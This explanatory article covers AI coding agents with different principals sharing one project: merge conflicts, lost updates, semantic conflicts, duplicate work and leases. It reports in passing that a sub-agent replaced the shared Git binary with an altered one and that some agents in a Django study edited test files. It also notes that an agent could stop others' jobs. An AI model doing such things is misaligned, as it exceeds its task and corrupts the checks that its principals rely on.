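# AI agents with different goals working on one project at the same time

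## What does it mean for agents with different goals to share one project?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as an editor, a terminal or a web service. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Several agents often work on one project at the same time, and when they have different principals, those principals may want different things and may not know of one another. The quality of the project then depends on how well the agents' changes fit together, as well as on how good each agent is. Most of the evidence comes from software, because automatic tests can check whether the combined work functions, but agents that book appointments or order dinner for a group face the same situation.

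### Two agents in one repository

Suppose Ana and Ben both work on a contact list program but have never spoken. One morning, Ana asks her agent to make the list ignore capital letters when it sorts, so that "de Vries" no longer comes after "Zhang". The same morning, Ben asks his agent to let users sort from Z to A. Each agent opens the project and rewrites the same line of code.

The project lives in a repository, which is a folder of files together with a record of their earlier versions. Most programmers manage repositories with a program called Git. An agent edits the files in a working directory, a folder that holds one version of the project. When it has something worth keeping, it makes a commit, which is a saved snapshot with a note on what changed. A branch is a line of successive commits. Most projects have a main branch, from which the finished product comes, and an agent usually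 starts its own branch so that its unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else. Merging combines the changes from one branch with those on another. On a site such as GitHub, the agent first opens a pull request, a page that proposes the merge and shows the changes so that people and automatic tests can check them. One repository can also have several working directories at once. The extra ones are called worktrees in Git, and Software Mansion's *Going 10x* recommends them as usually the lowest-overhead way to give each local agent its own folder.

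In Ana and Ben's program, the original line is `names.sort()`. Ana's agent changes it to `names.sort(key=str.lower)`. Ben's agent changes it to `names.sort(reverse=descending)`, where `descending` holds the user's choice. Each change correctly does what the agent's principal asked for. But Git merges text line by line, so it stops and reports a conflict when two branches have changed the same line in different ways. Keeping either version discards the other feature. A programmer who had read both requests would have quickly written `names.sort(key=str.lower, reverse=descending)`, but nobody in this example has read both. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with the same two sorting requests.

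### Planned teams and separate principals

Much of what is called multi-agent coding involves only one goal, set by one principal. A planner (a person, a script or a lead agent) splits the goal into parts and hands each part to a sub-agent. *Parallel subagents*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes the usual method. The planner draws a task graph, which shows what must come before each task. In the slides' example, one agent first settles the interface, meaning the names and data formats that the parts of the program will use to call each other. Work on the documentation, a parser and some speed benchmarks can then go ahead in parallel, and tests of the whole program wait until those are ready.

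A planner can also check beforehand whether two tasks may safely run side by side. Write R for the set of files a task reads and W for the set it writes. Tasks A and B are independent if

W_A ∩ (R_B ∪ W_B) = ∅ and W_B ∩ (R_A ∪ W_A) = ∅,

that is, if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. An agent that rewrites `api.py` conflicts with one that reads `api.py` in order to write tests for it, even though the two never write to the same file. The slides add a caution: two tasks can depend on a common rule that no list of files reveals. If one part of a program stores dates and another prints them, both must agree on the date format, wherever the code happens to sit.

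Dividing the work in advance does not guarantee that agents' work will fit together. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a job in which Kimi Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Moonshot, assigned the program to some sub-agents and the tests to others. Each had separate files, but there was no complete agreement on how the tests would call the program. The UT Austin slides retell an Anthropic experiment in which sixteen agents wrote a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. When the agents tried to use it to build the Linux operating system, all sixteen hit the same bug and their fixes conflicted. The extra agents did not help until a change in the set-up gave each one different files to examine.

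In both of those cases, though, someone knew the whole goal and could fix how the work was divided. Ana and Ben have no such person. Their agents can't apply the read-and-write test, because neither knows what the other is about to read or write, or even that the other exists. Mediratta and colleagues call this setting "multi-agent by necessity". Requests that arise separately go to separate agents unless someone collects them first, whereas a company that divides one goal among ten agents could have given it to one.

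In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood describe the general case, in which principals delegate to agents that then interact on the principals' behalf. A problem of control arises when an agent fails to act in line with its own principal's preferences, and a problem of cooperation arises when the agents fail to work well together. Ana and Ben's problem is purely one of cooperation, since both agents did as their principals asked and more obedient agents would have produced the same clash.

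### Four ways in which two requests can relate

How much trouble two agents are in depends on what their principals asked for, taken as a pair.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Separate solutions add up without further thought | One agent updates a version number while another sets a memory limit in a different part of the program |
| Complementary | The results work together only if both agents use the same interface | One agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, and the other writes code that expects a dictionary from it |
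| Contradictory | Separate solutions fail when combined mechanically, although one design could satisfy both | Two agents each add an option to the same command, and both options claim the same position in it |
| Incompatible | No outcome satisfies every principal | One principal wants a server program rewritten in Rust, another wants the same program in TypeScript |

Mediratta and colleagues define three kinds of requests: independent (which they call "non-interacting"), complementary and contradictory. Every pair of requests in ParallACT, their set of test problems, has a solution that would serve both developers. The example of incompatible goals comes from a different experiment, in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), where three agents each had orders to move the same program into a different language.

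Requests that are "contradictory" in this sense can both be met, although the word suggests that somebody has to lose. One line of code satisfies both Ana's and Ben's requests, and two options that claim the same position in a command can each have their own. Such requests need a better design, which an agent that learned of the other request could often supply. Incompatible goals cannot all be met. For example, a single program cannot be written wholly in Rust and wholly in TypeScript, so one principal must give way or somebody must change the assignment. That requires deciding whose wish counts, and it is not obvious that any of the agents has the authority to do so.

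The border is less sharp in practice than in the table. A principal who asked for Rust may only have wanted a faster program and might accept another way to get it. In that case, the instructions were incompatible but the goals were not. Scarce resources blur the border further. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes a scenario in which four researchers' agents have 92 jobs to run overnight on one budget of tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write and that providers charge for. The jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million, so no schedule finishes everything and the goals are, strictly speaking, incompatible. But some jobs matter much more than others, which leaves the agents plenty of room for a sensible compromise, unlike a choice between two programming languages.

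An agent cannot tell from its own instructions how its goal relates to the goals of other agents. If Ben had asked for a new icon, Ana's request would have been independent of his, but her agent would have received the same instructions.

### What the agents share

Files are the easiest thing to share, because each agent can work on its own copy and merge the changes later. Other parts of a project exist only once or are impractical to duplicate. If two agents install different versions of a program on the same running server, the one installed last replaces the other. In *When your agents start breaking each other's code*, Welty describes two parallel agents that independently changed the same file on the same day that one of them crashed the live system by creating database locks, which make other users of the data wait. Agents can also interfere with each other through minor shared objects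 that are easy to overlook. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* describes another case, in which two sub-agents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder to hold their own test files.

Time on the machines that run the tests can be scarce too. In a second scenario from Paliskara and colleagues, four people each want a faulty pull request fixed and merged before a release deadline. They share one or two test machines, which cannot test every request in time, so an agent that takes a slot for a trivial fix may displace an important one without touching its code. An agent sharing the token budget can interfere more directly, because the tool it uses to start jobs also lets it shrink or stop other people's jobs.

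The same group applied the idea outside software. In their model of a medical clinic, 17 to 52 agents each act for one caller and share a calendar that is already full, so fitting in an urgent appointment requires moving a routine one. In their group food orders, the agents fill one cart under a spending cap. In their lodging bookings, the travellers' shares must add up to the price, so if one person pays less, the rest must pay more between them.

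### Products that bring different people's agents together

Agents with different goals need only an ordinary repository to share a project, and repositories are busy. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on 577,045 pairs of pull requests that were active at the same time, though some pairs may have come from one person's agents. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, will alone write more than 20% of the public commits on GitHub by the end of 2026.

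Several 2026 products put agents into closer contact, but they differ in whose agents they connect. In the week of 3 August, Anthropic (2026) released cross-session messaging, which lets one running Claude Code session send a message to another, for instance to warn that a change is about to break something. According to Anthropic's manual page for the feature, *Cross-session messaging*, it connects a single person's sessions. Even on a shared computer, one user's sessions cannot deliver messages to another's, so the feature does not link Ana's agent to Ben's.

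Claude Tag, which came out in June, serves several people through one agent. Users of Slack, a workplace chat service, can add Claude to a channel and give it tasks there. Anthropic says 65% of its product team's code comes from an internal version of the tool. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), each channel has one Claude that deals with everyone in it, so if Ana and Ben used the same channel, a single agent could see both requests. This makes Claude Tag more like a coordinator, an agent that receives every principal's request, than a group of separate agents. However, administrators can confine each Claude's memory and access to chosen channels, and an organisation that connected two such channels to one codebase could recreate Ana and Ben's problem.

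Slack Code, which Slack presented in August, comes closer to a shared space for agents from different makers. When a user mentions Claude, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Vercel or ChatGPT in a conversation, the agent opens a channel for the task, where colleagues can follow the discussion and the code changes. TechRepublic's *Slack Code* reports that users can call only agents they already have access to. The channel for Ben's task would help Ana only if she or her agent thought to look there. Agents can also address each other. In an example from Slack's *Infrastructure for AI Agents & Agentic Operations*, an agent that sorts incoming problems tags Devin to produce a fix. The same page lists standard protocols for passing work between agents as "coming soon".

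Shopping is a simpler example. Paliskara and colleagues point out that several people's agents can add items to one group cart at DoorDash, the food-delivery company. DoorDash's command-line tool for this kind of use is still in beta with a waiting list, but it places real orders, as Freestyle warns in *Run DoorDash CLI in a sandbox*.

### Why people use separate agents at all

A single agent for everybody would at least have seen both sorting requests. Part of the reason for using separate agents is speed, since Ben does not want to wait until Ana's task is done. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, the research group Epoch AI expects that as agents take on longer tasks, the benefits of working in parallel will become too large to ignore, and that the agents will need to coordinate to avoid getting in each other's way.

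Privacy is another reason to give people their own agents. An agent that works for one person can read that person's mail and private documents, while an agent that serves a whole team must either do without them or risk repeating their contents to the wrong colleague. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) urges teams to work in the open wherever they can, but recommends a private conversation between one person and one AI for sensitive matters. The other agents then cannot learn what the private one has promised to do.

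Mediratta and colleagues also argue that a central agent would be a bottleneck on large projects. For some codebases, it would have to gather requests from thousands or tens of thousands of principals before work could begin, and if it failed, all work would stop. The argument has much less force for a team of five, who could put their requests in one place if they wanted to. Often nobody has chosen between a central agent and separate ones. Anthropic warns that without clear roles, people end up running private fleets of agents on the side, and Paliskara and colleagues observe that systems of many users and many agents arise on their own. Ana and Ben each opened a tool they already had, and it didn't require them to ask who else was working on the project.

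## What goes wrong when two agents change a project at the same time?

Two agents can damage each other's work in several ways, many of which produce no error message. The simplest is when both save to the same file.

### Lost updates

Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents work in one shared folder instead of on separate branches. The file that holds the contact list code is at version 7 when both agents open it.

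| Time | Ana's agent | Ben's agent | File in the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Reads version 7 | | Version 7 |
| 9:01 | | Reads version 7 | Version 7 |
| 9:04 | Saves version 8, which is version 7 plus Ana's change | | Version 8, with Ana's change |
| 9:06 | | Saves version 9, which is version 7 plus Ben's change | Version 9, with Ben's change only |

Ana's change is gone because Ben's agent built version 9 from a copy it had read before Ana's agent saved. Programmers call this a lost update. Both saves succeeded, so neither agent received an error, and Ana's agent may already have told her it had finished. This can happen even when the changes are to different parts of the file. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that speeds up a function while another fixes a bug in a different function of the same file. If each agent writes back the whole file, the last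 one to save also restores the old text of the function the other agent changed.

Ordinary programs run the same risk, but they usually read a value and write it back within milliseconds. An agent reads a file, spends seconds or minutes generating text, and only then writes. Suppose that other agents save a given file once every ten minutes on average, at random moments. The chance that at least one of those saves falls between an agent's read and its next write is

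P = 1 − e^(−T/10),

where T is the gap in minutes. With a gap of 50 milliseconds, P is about 0.008%. With a gap of two minutes, it is about 18%. This is why Yang and colleagues argue that many failures which people put down to poor communication between agents are really problems of simultaneous access, which database designers have studied for decades.

Lost updates occur in real agent software. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) reproduced one that was listed as an open fault in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance. In a test reported in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time and silently overwrote one another in all 20 trials. This was almost inevitable because the system kept whichever write came last, and the test doesn't show how often agents would write to the same place in ordinary work.

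*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* gives a better idea, at least for agents on one team. Its researchers read the records of 1,062 runs and found 804 coordination failures. Of these, 213 (26.5%) were uncoordinated writes to the same or related files, and in 120 of those cases an agent overwrote a deliverable. In one run, the main agent had already written and built a program when a sub-agent replaced two of the program's files with a differently organised version. The main agent noticed, fixed the mismatched files and passed the test. Ana's and Ben's agents have no main agent to notice such a problem.

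### How Git merges two branches

Separate branches prevent this sort of silent overwriting because Git combines the changes with a three-way merge instead of keeping only the latest file.

1. Git finds the common ancestor, the most recent commit that both branches contain.
2. It compares each branch's version of a file with the ancestor's version, to find out which lines each branch has changed.
3. It goes through the file passage by passage and decides what to keep.

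| Ana's branch | Ben's branch | What Git keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The ancestor's text |
| Changed | Unchanged | Ana's text |
| Unchanged | Changed | Ben's text |
| Changed | Changed in the same way | The new text, once |
| Changed | Changed in a different way | Neither: Git reports a textual conflict |

If a line appears in only one of the two new versions, Git needs the ancestor to determine whether one agent added the line or the other deleted it.

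The sorting example falls in the last row, since both branches changed the ancestor's `names.sort()` in different ways. According to Git's manual, Git then keeps all three versions of the file on record and marks the disputed passage in the working copy, with both new texts inside it. Somebody has to decide what goes there. Keeping both lines looks like a fair compromise, but it doesn't work:

```python
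names.sort(key=str.lower)
names.sort(reverse=descending)
```

The second line sorts the whole list again, this time with case sensitivity, which undoes Ana's change. If the lines are swapped, the list always runs from A to Z and Ben's option has no effect. Only the combined line, `names.sort(key=str.lower, reverse=descending)`, does what both principals want.

Two agents' changes can also conflict over whole files. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 167 pairs of conflicting pull requests made by agents. In 26.8% of the individual conflicts, one side had edited a file that the other had deleted, and in 15.1% both had created a file with the same name but different contents. In another 57.6%, both sides had edited the same passage.

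Two agents' branches can have a textual conflict even if the agents edit different files. Suppose Ana's agent starts its branch on Monday and edits `sort.py`. On Tuesday, a colleague changes the same lines of `sort.py` on the main branch. On Wednesday, Ben's agent starts a branch from the main branch and edits only `icons.py`. If somebody then merges Ana's branch with Ben's, Git compares both with their common ancestor, which is Monday's version. Ben's branch inherited Tuesday's change, so Git reports a conflict in `sort.py`.

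The same research group reanalysed the 167 conflicts in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* and found that in 79 of them (47.3%) the two pull requests had edited no file in common. The researchers could rebuild 48 of those pairs from a shared starting point, and all 48 merged cleanly. A tool that only compared lists of edited files would have missed nearly half of the conflicts in this sample.

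### Changes that merge cleanly and still fail

A textual conflict is at least visible. A semantic conflict arises when two edits merge cleanly as text but do not work together. The sorting requests can produce one if Ben's agent solves its task slightly differently. Say the original function removes empty names, sorts the rest with `names.sort()`, prints how many there are and returns the list. Ana's agent changes the sorting line as before. Ben's agent leaves that line alone and adds a second sort further down, for users who want Z to A. Git merges the two branches without complaint:

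```python
def contact_list(names, descending=False):  # Ben
    names = [n for n in names if n]
    names.sort(key=str.lower)               # Ana
    print(len(names), "contacts")
    if descending:                          # Ben
        names.sort(reverse=True)            # Ben
    return names
```

The list now ignores capitalization when sorted from A to Z, as Ana wanted, but not when sorted from Z to A. There, "de Vries" comes before "Zhang" because Python ranks every lower-case letter after every capital. Each agent's solution was correct on its own. The tests might all pass on the merged program, because Ana's would check only the normal order, which was the only one when her agent wrote them, and Ben's might use only names that begin with a capital. The fix is to replace both sorts with the same combined line as before, but this time nothing prompts anyone to write it.

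Complementary requests can fail in the same way. In the contact program, the mismatch that Mediratta and colleagues describe, between a returned list and an expected dictionary, might look like this:

```python
# contacts.py, by Ana's agent
def find_contact(name):
    return [name, "555-0101"]

# card.py, by Ben's agent
phone = find_contact("Zhang")["phone"]
```

The two pieces are in different files, so Git reports no conflict. But a Python list has numbered positions instead of a dictionary's labels, so the program stops with an error when it reaches Ben's line. Xu and colleagues call such a clash a build conflict if it shows up when a compiler checks the combined code. Python doesn't require such a check, so the error may not appear until somebody looks up a phone number.

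The most troublesome semantic conflicts produce no error. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, describe a shop program that reads its prices from a database. One agent makes the program faster by adding a cache, a store of recently looked-up prices, and changes the function that updates a price so that it also removes the old price from the cache. Meanwhile, another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once. This function writes only to the database, because the second agent's copy of the project has no cache. After the merge, the program looks up an item's price, 100, and caches it. Someone then uses the bulk update to reduce the price to 80, but the program keeps charging 100. The first agent's change required every price update to remove the old price from the cache, and the second agent's code broke that rule even though the two agents edited different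 lines.

As the programmer Adron Hall writes in *AI agent collisions* (2026), a clean merge proves only that Git could combine the files. It is no evidence that the resulting application makes sense.

### Damage outside the code

Agents that share a working directory can disrupt each other's work before they commit anything. *Multi-Agent Coordination in a Shared Working Tree* (Victor, 2026) describes five agents that ran in one directory with no information about each other. On 20 March one of them switched to another branch to look at earlier work. A working directory holds one branch at a time, so the switch changed the files for all five agents, and Victor reports that it wiped out fourteen stages of another agent's uncommitted work.

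The account doesn't fully explain how the work was lost. According to Git's manual, Git cancels a branch switch that would lose local changes unless the user adds an option to discard or merge them, so an ordinary switch should not have destroyed the work. Victor names the command as `git checkout` but gives no options. An option that discards changes would explain the loss, and so would the form of the command that restores old copies of particular files, which overwrites newer ones without asking.

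The next day, one agent was converting more than 50 files for Victor when another switched branches to compare the results with an earlier state. The first agent kept writing, so its new files were mixed with those of the wrong branch. Victor noticed only when the job was supposedly complete and the output made no sense. An agent can also accidentally commit another agent's half-finished files if it tells Git to include everything in the directory.

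*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) mentions the smaller problem that agents in the same directory interfere with each other even when they edit different files, because Git locks its list of what will go into the next commit while a command is changing it. Worktrees solve these problems by giving each agent its own directory, but they separate only the code. Agents still share databases, ports and outside services unless somebody separates those too.

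Programs on one machine can reach each other through numbered addresses called ports. If two agents try to start the contact program on port 3000, the second copy normally fails to start, which is harmless if the second agent notices. If it overlooks the failure and runs its tests anyway, they connect to the other agent's version of the program and may pass or fail because of code the second agent has never seen.

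Databases cause trouble both while the agents work and after they merge. Programmers change how a database stores its data by writing a script called a migration, and many projects number their migrations so that they run in the right order. Suppose the last one is number 41. Ana's agent writes `0042_add_birthday.sql` and Ben's writes `0042_add_nickname.sql`. Git merges them cleanly because the files have different names. But *The Multi-Agent Coordination Problem* warns that two migrations with the same number can make the deployment fail, which keeps the new version from reaching users. If the agents share a test database, one can break the other's program before they merge. Once Ana's agent has run a migration that renames a column, Ben's program, which still uses the old name, stops working even though nobody has touched its files.

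Hall says files that tools generate automatically can also cause problems. Two agents may each create the same file from different versions of a database design, and each may pass its own tests. Agents can also alter the tools they share. In one run in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, a sub-agent replaced the machine's copy of Git with an altered one, and every later command that called Git used it. The researchers attribute 54 of their 804 failures (6.7%) to contamination of a shared environment.

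Repairing the code later cannot undo some effects. Khan describes a made-up case in which an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and starts preparing a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the traveller has another agent move the trip to 21 June. The first agent then books a flight for the 14th. Git can restore an old version of a file, but it cannot cancel a ticket or recall an email. In a pilot with GPT-4o agents, Khan found that agents acted on out-of-date values in 1%, 35% or 100% of cases, depending on the kind of work. Khan had designed the tasks at the two extremes to produce very low and very high rates, so the spread mainly shows how much the rate depends on the way agents share information.

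### How often agents' changes conflict as text

The largest count of textual conflicts comes from *AgenticFlict*, by Ogenrwot and Businge (2026). They began with 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents and kept the 142,652 that were still open or closed without merging. They could reconstruct the state of the project and try the merge for 107,026 of these. Git reported a conflict in 29,609 cases, or 27.67%. A typical conflicting pull request had conflicts in two files.

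Larger pull requests conflicted much more often than the smallest ones. Among the smallest, with a median of two changed lines, 9.9% conflicted. The rate was nearly 30% at a median of 25 lines and rose only slightly, to about 33%, for larger changes. Rates also ranged from about 15% for GitHub Copilot to about 32% for OpenAI's Codex, but these are not directly comparable because the two agents worked on different projects and on changes of different sizes. Codex produced 69% of the sample, so the overall rate largely reflects its results.

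Ogenrwot and Businge found conflicts in more than a quarter of the agents' pull requests they tested, but this doesn't tell us how often agents collide with one another. They merged each pull request with the branch it was meant to join, and the conflicting change on that branch could have come from a person, another agent or the same agent a week earlier. They also left out every pull request that had been successfully merged, which is the great majority, because Git doesn't preserve the conflicts that people resolve before a merge. Since a conflict can keep a pull request from being merged, the sample probably contains more than its share of them. The 29,609 conflicts amount to only 3.2% of the original collection. The true rate for all agents' pull requests must be higher, because some of the merged ones will have had conflicts too, but we can't tell from the data how much higher.

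There is also no comparable human baseline, so whether agents cause more conflicts than human programmers is still an open question. Ogenrwot and Businge cite an earlier study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, but that study counted merges people carried out, not trial merges of unfinished work.

Xu and colleagues tested a situation closer to Ana and Ben's by merging agents' pull requests with each other. From each of 747 repositories, they took one pair of pull requests that were open at the same time, and they could test 716 of the pairs. Conflicts occurred in 119 of 601 pairs (19.8%) when both pull requests came from the same product, and in 48 of 115 (41.7%) when they came from different products. Source code made up 84.4% of the conflicting files.

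The follow-up study weakens the evidence from these two rates that agents from different makers conflict more often. Among 60 repositories that had a pair of each kind, 17 of the same-product pairs and 26 of the mixed pairs conflicted, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.078). Repositories where people use several products may also be busier or harder to work on. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and agents have changed a great deal since. The data identify the product behind each pull request but not the principal.

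Textual conflicts between two simultaneous pull requests therefore seem to be routine in an ordinary busy project, affecting roughly one pair in five. But in the follow-up's much larger set, only 7.38% of simultaneous pairs had edited any of the same files.

### How often clean merges fail

Semantic conflicts are harder to count, because someone has to run the combined program. Xia and colleagues did this with Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. They looked for pairs of past pull requests that had edited at least one common source file, and had an AI agent solve each of the two tasks afresh, without seeing the other solution. Then they merged the solutions and ran the tests for both tasks. If F_A and F_B are the sets of tests that fail with one solution alone, and F_AB is the set that fails with both together, the number of failures caused by the combination is

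Δ = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|,

that is, the number of tests that fail on the merged program but pass with either solution on its own.

Most of the many apparent clashes in the first results were grading mistakes. The researchers had tested each solution only on its own task, but the merged program on both. If one solution alone broke a test for the other task, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like a clash. Some agents had also edited the test files. After the researchers corrected both problems, only one of 834 runs on 417 pairs showed a new failure, in a single test.

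The way the pairs were selected explains much of this reassuring number. All of them came from pull requests that people had reviewed and merged, so any incompatibility between the two designs had probably already been resolved. The researchers also discarded pairs whose original human solutions conflicted as text, about 36% of the candidates in a typical batch. The count also depends on the tests. It would not include the fault in Ana and Ben's Z-to-A list if neither set of tests tried that order with a lower-case name.

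Xia and colleagues then built cases where a clash was likely. They took 12 existing helper functions from Django and had a script change each one in three separate ways, by renaming it, adding a required argument, or changing the form of its result. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 had to write a new function that used the old helper. One helper, `phone2numeric`, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. The agent's new function removed spaces and hyphens and then called `phone2numeric`, which the script had by then renamed. They ran each combination of helper and change three times, and 105 of the 108 runs (97%) merged cleanly and then failed.

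The script broke a function that the agent had been told to use, so the 97% failure rate doesn't show how often real clean merges fail. The near-zero rate in the other result doesn't show this either. A better model would have done little better, because nothing in its copy of the project revealed the change. When the researchers gave the agent an accurate description of the finished change, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded. Some of the rest failed because the agent edited the helper function itself and caused a textual conflict.

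The everyday rate lies somewhere between these two extremes, but nobody has measured it. Xia and colleagues say measuring it would require records of agents' parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it, including the commit both agents started from and each agent's original changes.

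## How can agents avoid doing the same work twice?

Two agents can also waste effort without damaging anything. Suppose one of the contact program's tests fails every time it runs. Ana's agent notices the failure while working on capital letters, Ben's agent notices it while working on the Z-to-A option, and each spends ten minutes on a repair. The project needs only one repair, so someone will discard the other after paying for the agent's work and perhaps reviewing it.

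### How much overlap chance alone produces

Imagine that N agents each pick one of M tasks at random, and none can see what the others pick. A given agent misses a given task with probability 1 − 1/M, so all N agents miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^N. The expected number of distinct tasks that get picked is therefore

D = M(1 − (1 − 1/M)^N).

If 8 agents each pick one of 8 tasks independently and uniformly at random, they cover about 5.25 different tasks on average. Nearly three agents duplicate work, and nearly three tasks get no attention. The chance that all eight agents pick different tasks is 0.24%. A longer list reduces duplication considerably, since 8 agents choosing from 80 tasks cover about 7.66 different tasks on average.

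The formula assumes that every task is equally attractive. If some look better than others, there is more overlap. Let p_k be the probability that an agent picks task k. Two agents with the same preferences pick the same task with probability

p_1² + p_2² + … + p_M²,

which is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, and is then 1/M. Say each of the eight agents has an even chance of going for one favourite task and otherwise picks at random among the other seven. They then cover about 4.13 tasks instead of 5.25.

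Identical agents with the same information can do no better than chance at choosing different targets unless something sets them apart. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any number of agents. With two agents and eight targets, the chance of choosing differently is at most 7/8. To clear all eight targets in four rounds, the agents must choose differently in every round, which has a chance of at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. This limit holds for every model, prompt and temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is).

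### Why copies of one model choose alike

Real agents' choices are far from random. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time and asked them to build a game together, 18 of them each created a Git branch named `mvp-game-loop`. So at least 35% of all possible pairs of agents chose the same name, though they could have used almost any name. This suggests that many of the agents started with the same part of the game, although agents can use the same branch name for different tasks.

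Another group of agents were each told to make something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

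According to Anthropic, only three things distinguish one agent from another: the underlying model, the software around it, and its context, meaning the text it has been given so far. If all three are the same, the agents tend to act alike even when they have many options. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and come from different companies. Ana's and Ben's agents, for example, have different instructions, but once both are looking at the same failing test, most of what matters for their next decision is the same.

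Yuan and colleagues tested whether agents can stop making the same choices on their own. Two copies of a model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had ten rounds to collect eight coloured balls. If both chose the same ball, neither got it. Even with one copy named Leader and the other Follower, the pair never finished when the temperature was zero. Both copies chose the most obvious ball, drew the same conclusion when neither got it, and chose the same ball again. At a higher temperature, they sometimes chose different balls.

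In the main experiment, which added two similar games, pairs that only reasoned about the situation succeeded in 40.7% of attempts. Asking each agent to predict the other raised this to 72.7%. Success reached 99.3% with the paper's own method, which told each agent to work out how the whole team should divide the targets and then take the part that belonged to its role. With a list of tasks, for example, agent 1 might take the odd-numbered ones and agent 2 the even-numbered ones. The agents don't need to exchange messages, but each has to know that the other exists, which of the two it is, and that both are looking at the same list.

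Some newer models can find such a division without special instructions. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of copies play one-round games, including one in which both players gain by choosing different actions. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible result to +1 for the best, with 0 for the theoretical result of random mixing. In that game, several small models that anyone can download scored below −0.5, far worse than chance, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Interchangeable copies could not have done so well, so something must have told them apart, probably that the experiment addressed one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of games for four or more agents because of the cost, so it is unclear whether the skill extends to larger groups.

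### Duplicate work in real repositories

Software maintainers already see a lot of duplicate fixes from agents. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers 8,106 pull requests in which agents tried to fix a fault. Maintainers had closed 2,113 of them without merging. In a random sample of 326 of these, 72 (22.1%) had failed because another pull request had already solved the problem. This was the most common reason, ahead of failed tests at 18.1%. If the sample is representative, about 6% of all 8,106 pull requests ended this way.

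*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covered rejected pull requests of every kind and classed 142 of 600 as duplicates. The two results agree closely, but they are not independent because both samples come from the same collection. Neither result shows who wrote the other pull request, which could have been a person, someone else's agent, or the same agent on a second attempt. In one of the paper's examples, a maintainer closed a pull request because a different one had combined several changes, which isn't quite the same as two agents unknowingly doing one job.

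Both counts also leave out work that never reached a pull request. Sarkar (2026) points out in *Before the Pull Request* that an agent may stop halfway through a task when it discovers that someone else has finished it, leaving no sign of the wasted effort in the project's history.

### Reserving a task

The obvious remedy is to let an agent reserve a task before it starts. A lock is a record that says one agent has the task and the others should keep away. The trouble with a plain lock is that an agent may crash while holding it, and then the task stays reserved forever. A lease is a lock with a time limit. It works in four steps:

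1. **Acquire.** The agent checks that the task is free and writes down its own name and an expiry time, say 15 minutes ahead. The check and the write must happen as one indivisible operation. Otherwise two agents can both see a free task and both reserve it.
2. **Renew.** If the agent needs longer, it moves the expiry time forward before the 15 minutes are up.
3. **Release.** When the agent finishes, it deletes the record. It should first make sure that the record is still its own, because another agent may have taken over an expired lease.
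4. **Expire.** If the agent crashes, it stops renewing. After at most 15 minutes, the task is free again.

A long lease blocks the task for longer after a crash, but a short one may run out while the agent is still working, since an agent can easily spend several minutes waiting for a test run or for a person's permission. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* notes that Claude can't tell time and will run tests for hours. It therefore seems safer to have the surrounding software renew the lease than to rely on the model to remember.

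An agent that pauses for too long can do more harm than one that crashes, because it may resume work. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes a program that takes a lease on a file and then freezes. The lease runs out, and a second program takes it and changes the file. The first program then resumes and, because it hasn't detected that its lease expired, overwrites the second program's change. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't prevent this, because the program can freeze between the check and the write.

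Kleppmann solves this by numbering the leases. The first program gets number 33 and the second gets 34, and each sends its number with every write. Once the storage system has accepted a write with number 34, it rejects any that arrives with 33. Kleppmann calls these numbers fencing tokens.

How much precaution a lock needs depends on what it is for. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that protect data. If an effort-saving lock occasionally fails, two agents do the same job and the extra work is wasted, whereas the failure of a data-protecting lock may damage a file. A simple lease is good enough to prevent most duplicate work, but it should not be a shared file's only protection against lost updates.

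Most leases that agents use are advisory, meaning nothing enforces them. An agent that doesn't know about a lease, or forgets to check it, can work on the task anyway. If Ana's agent reserves a failing test by writing to a file that Ben's agent doesn't know about, Ben's agent can still work on the same test. A storage system can enforce fencing tokens by checking them, but this only blocks writes from an agent whose lease has expired, after that agent has already done the work.

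### Deadlock and starvation

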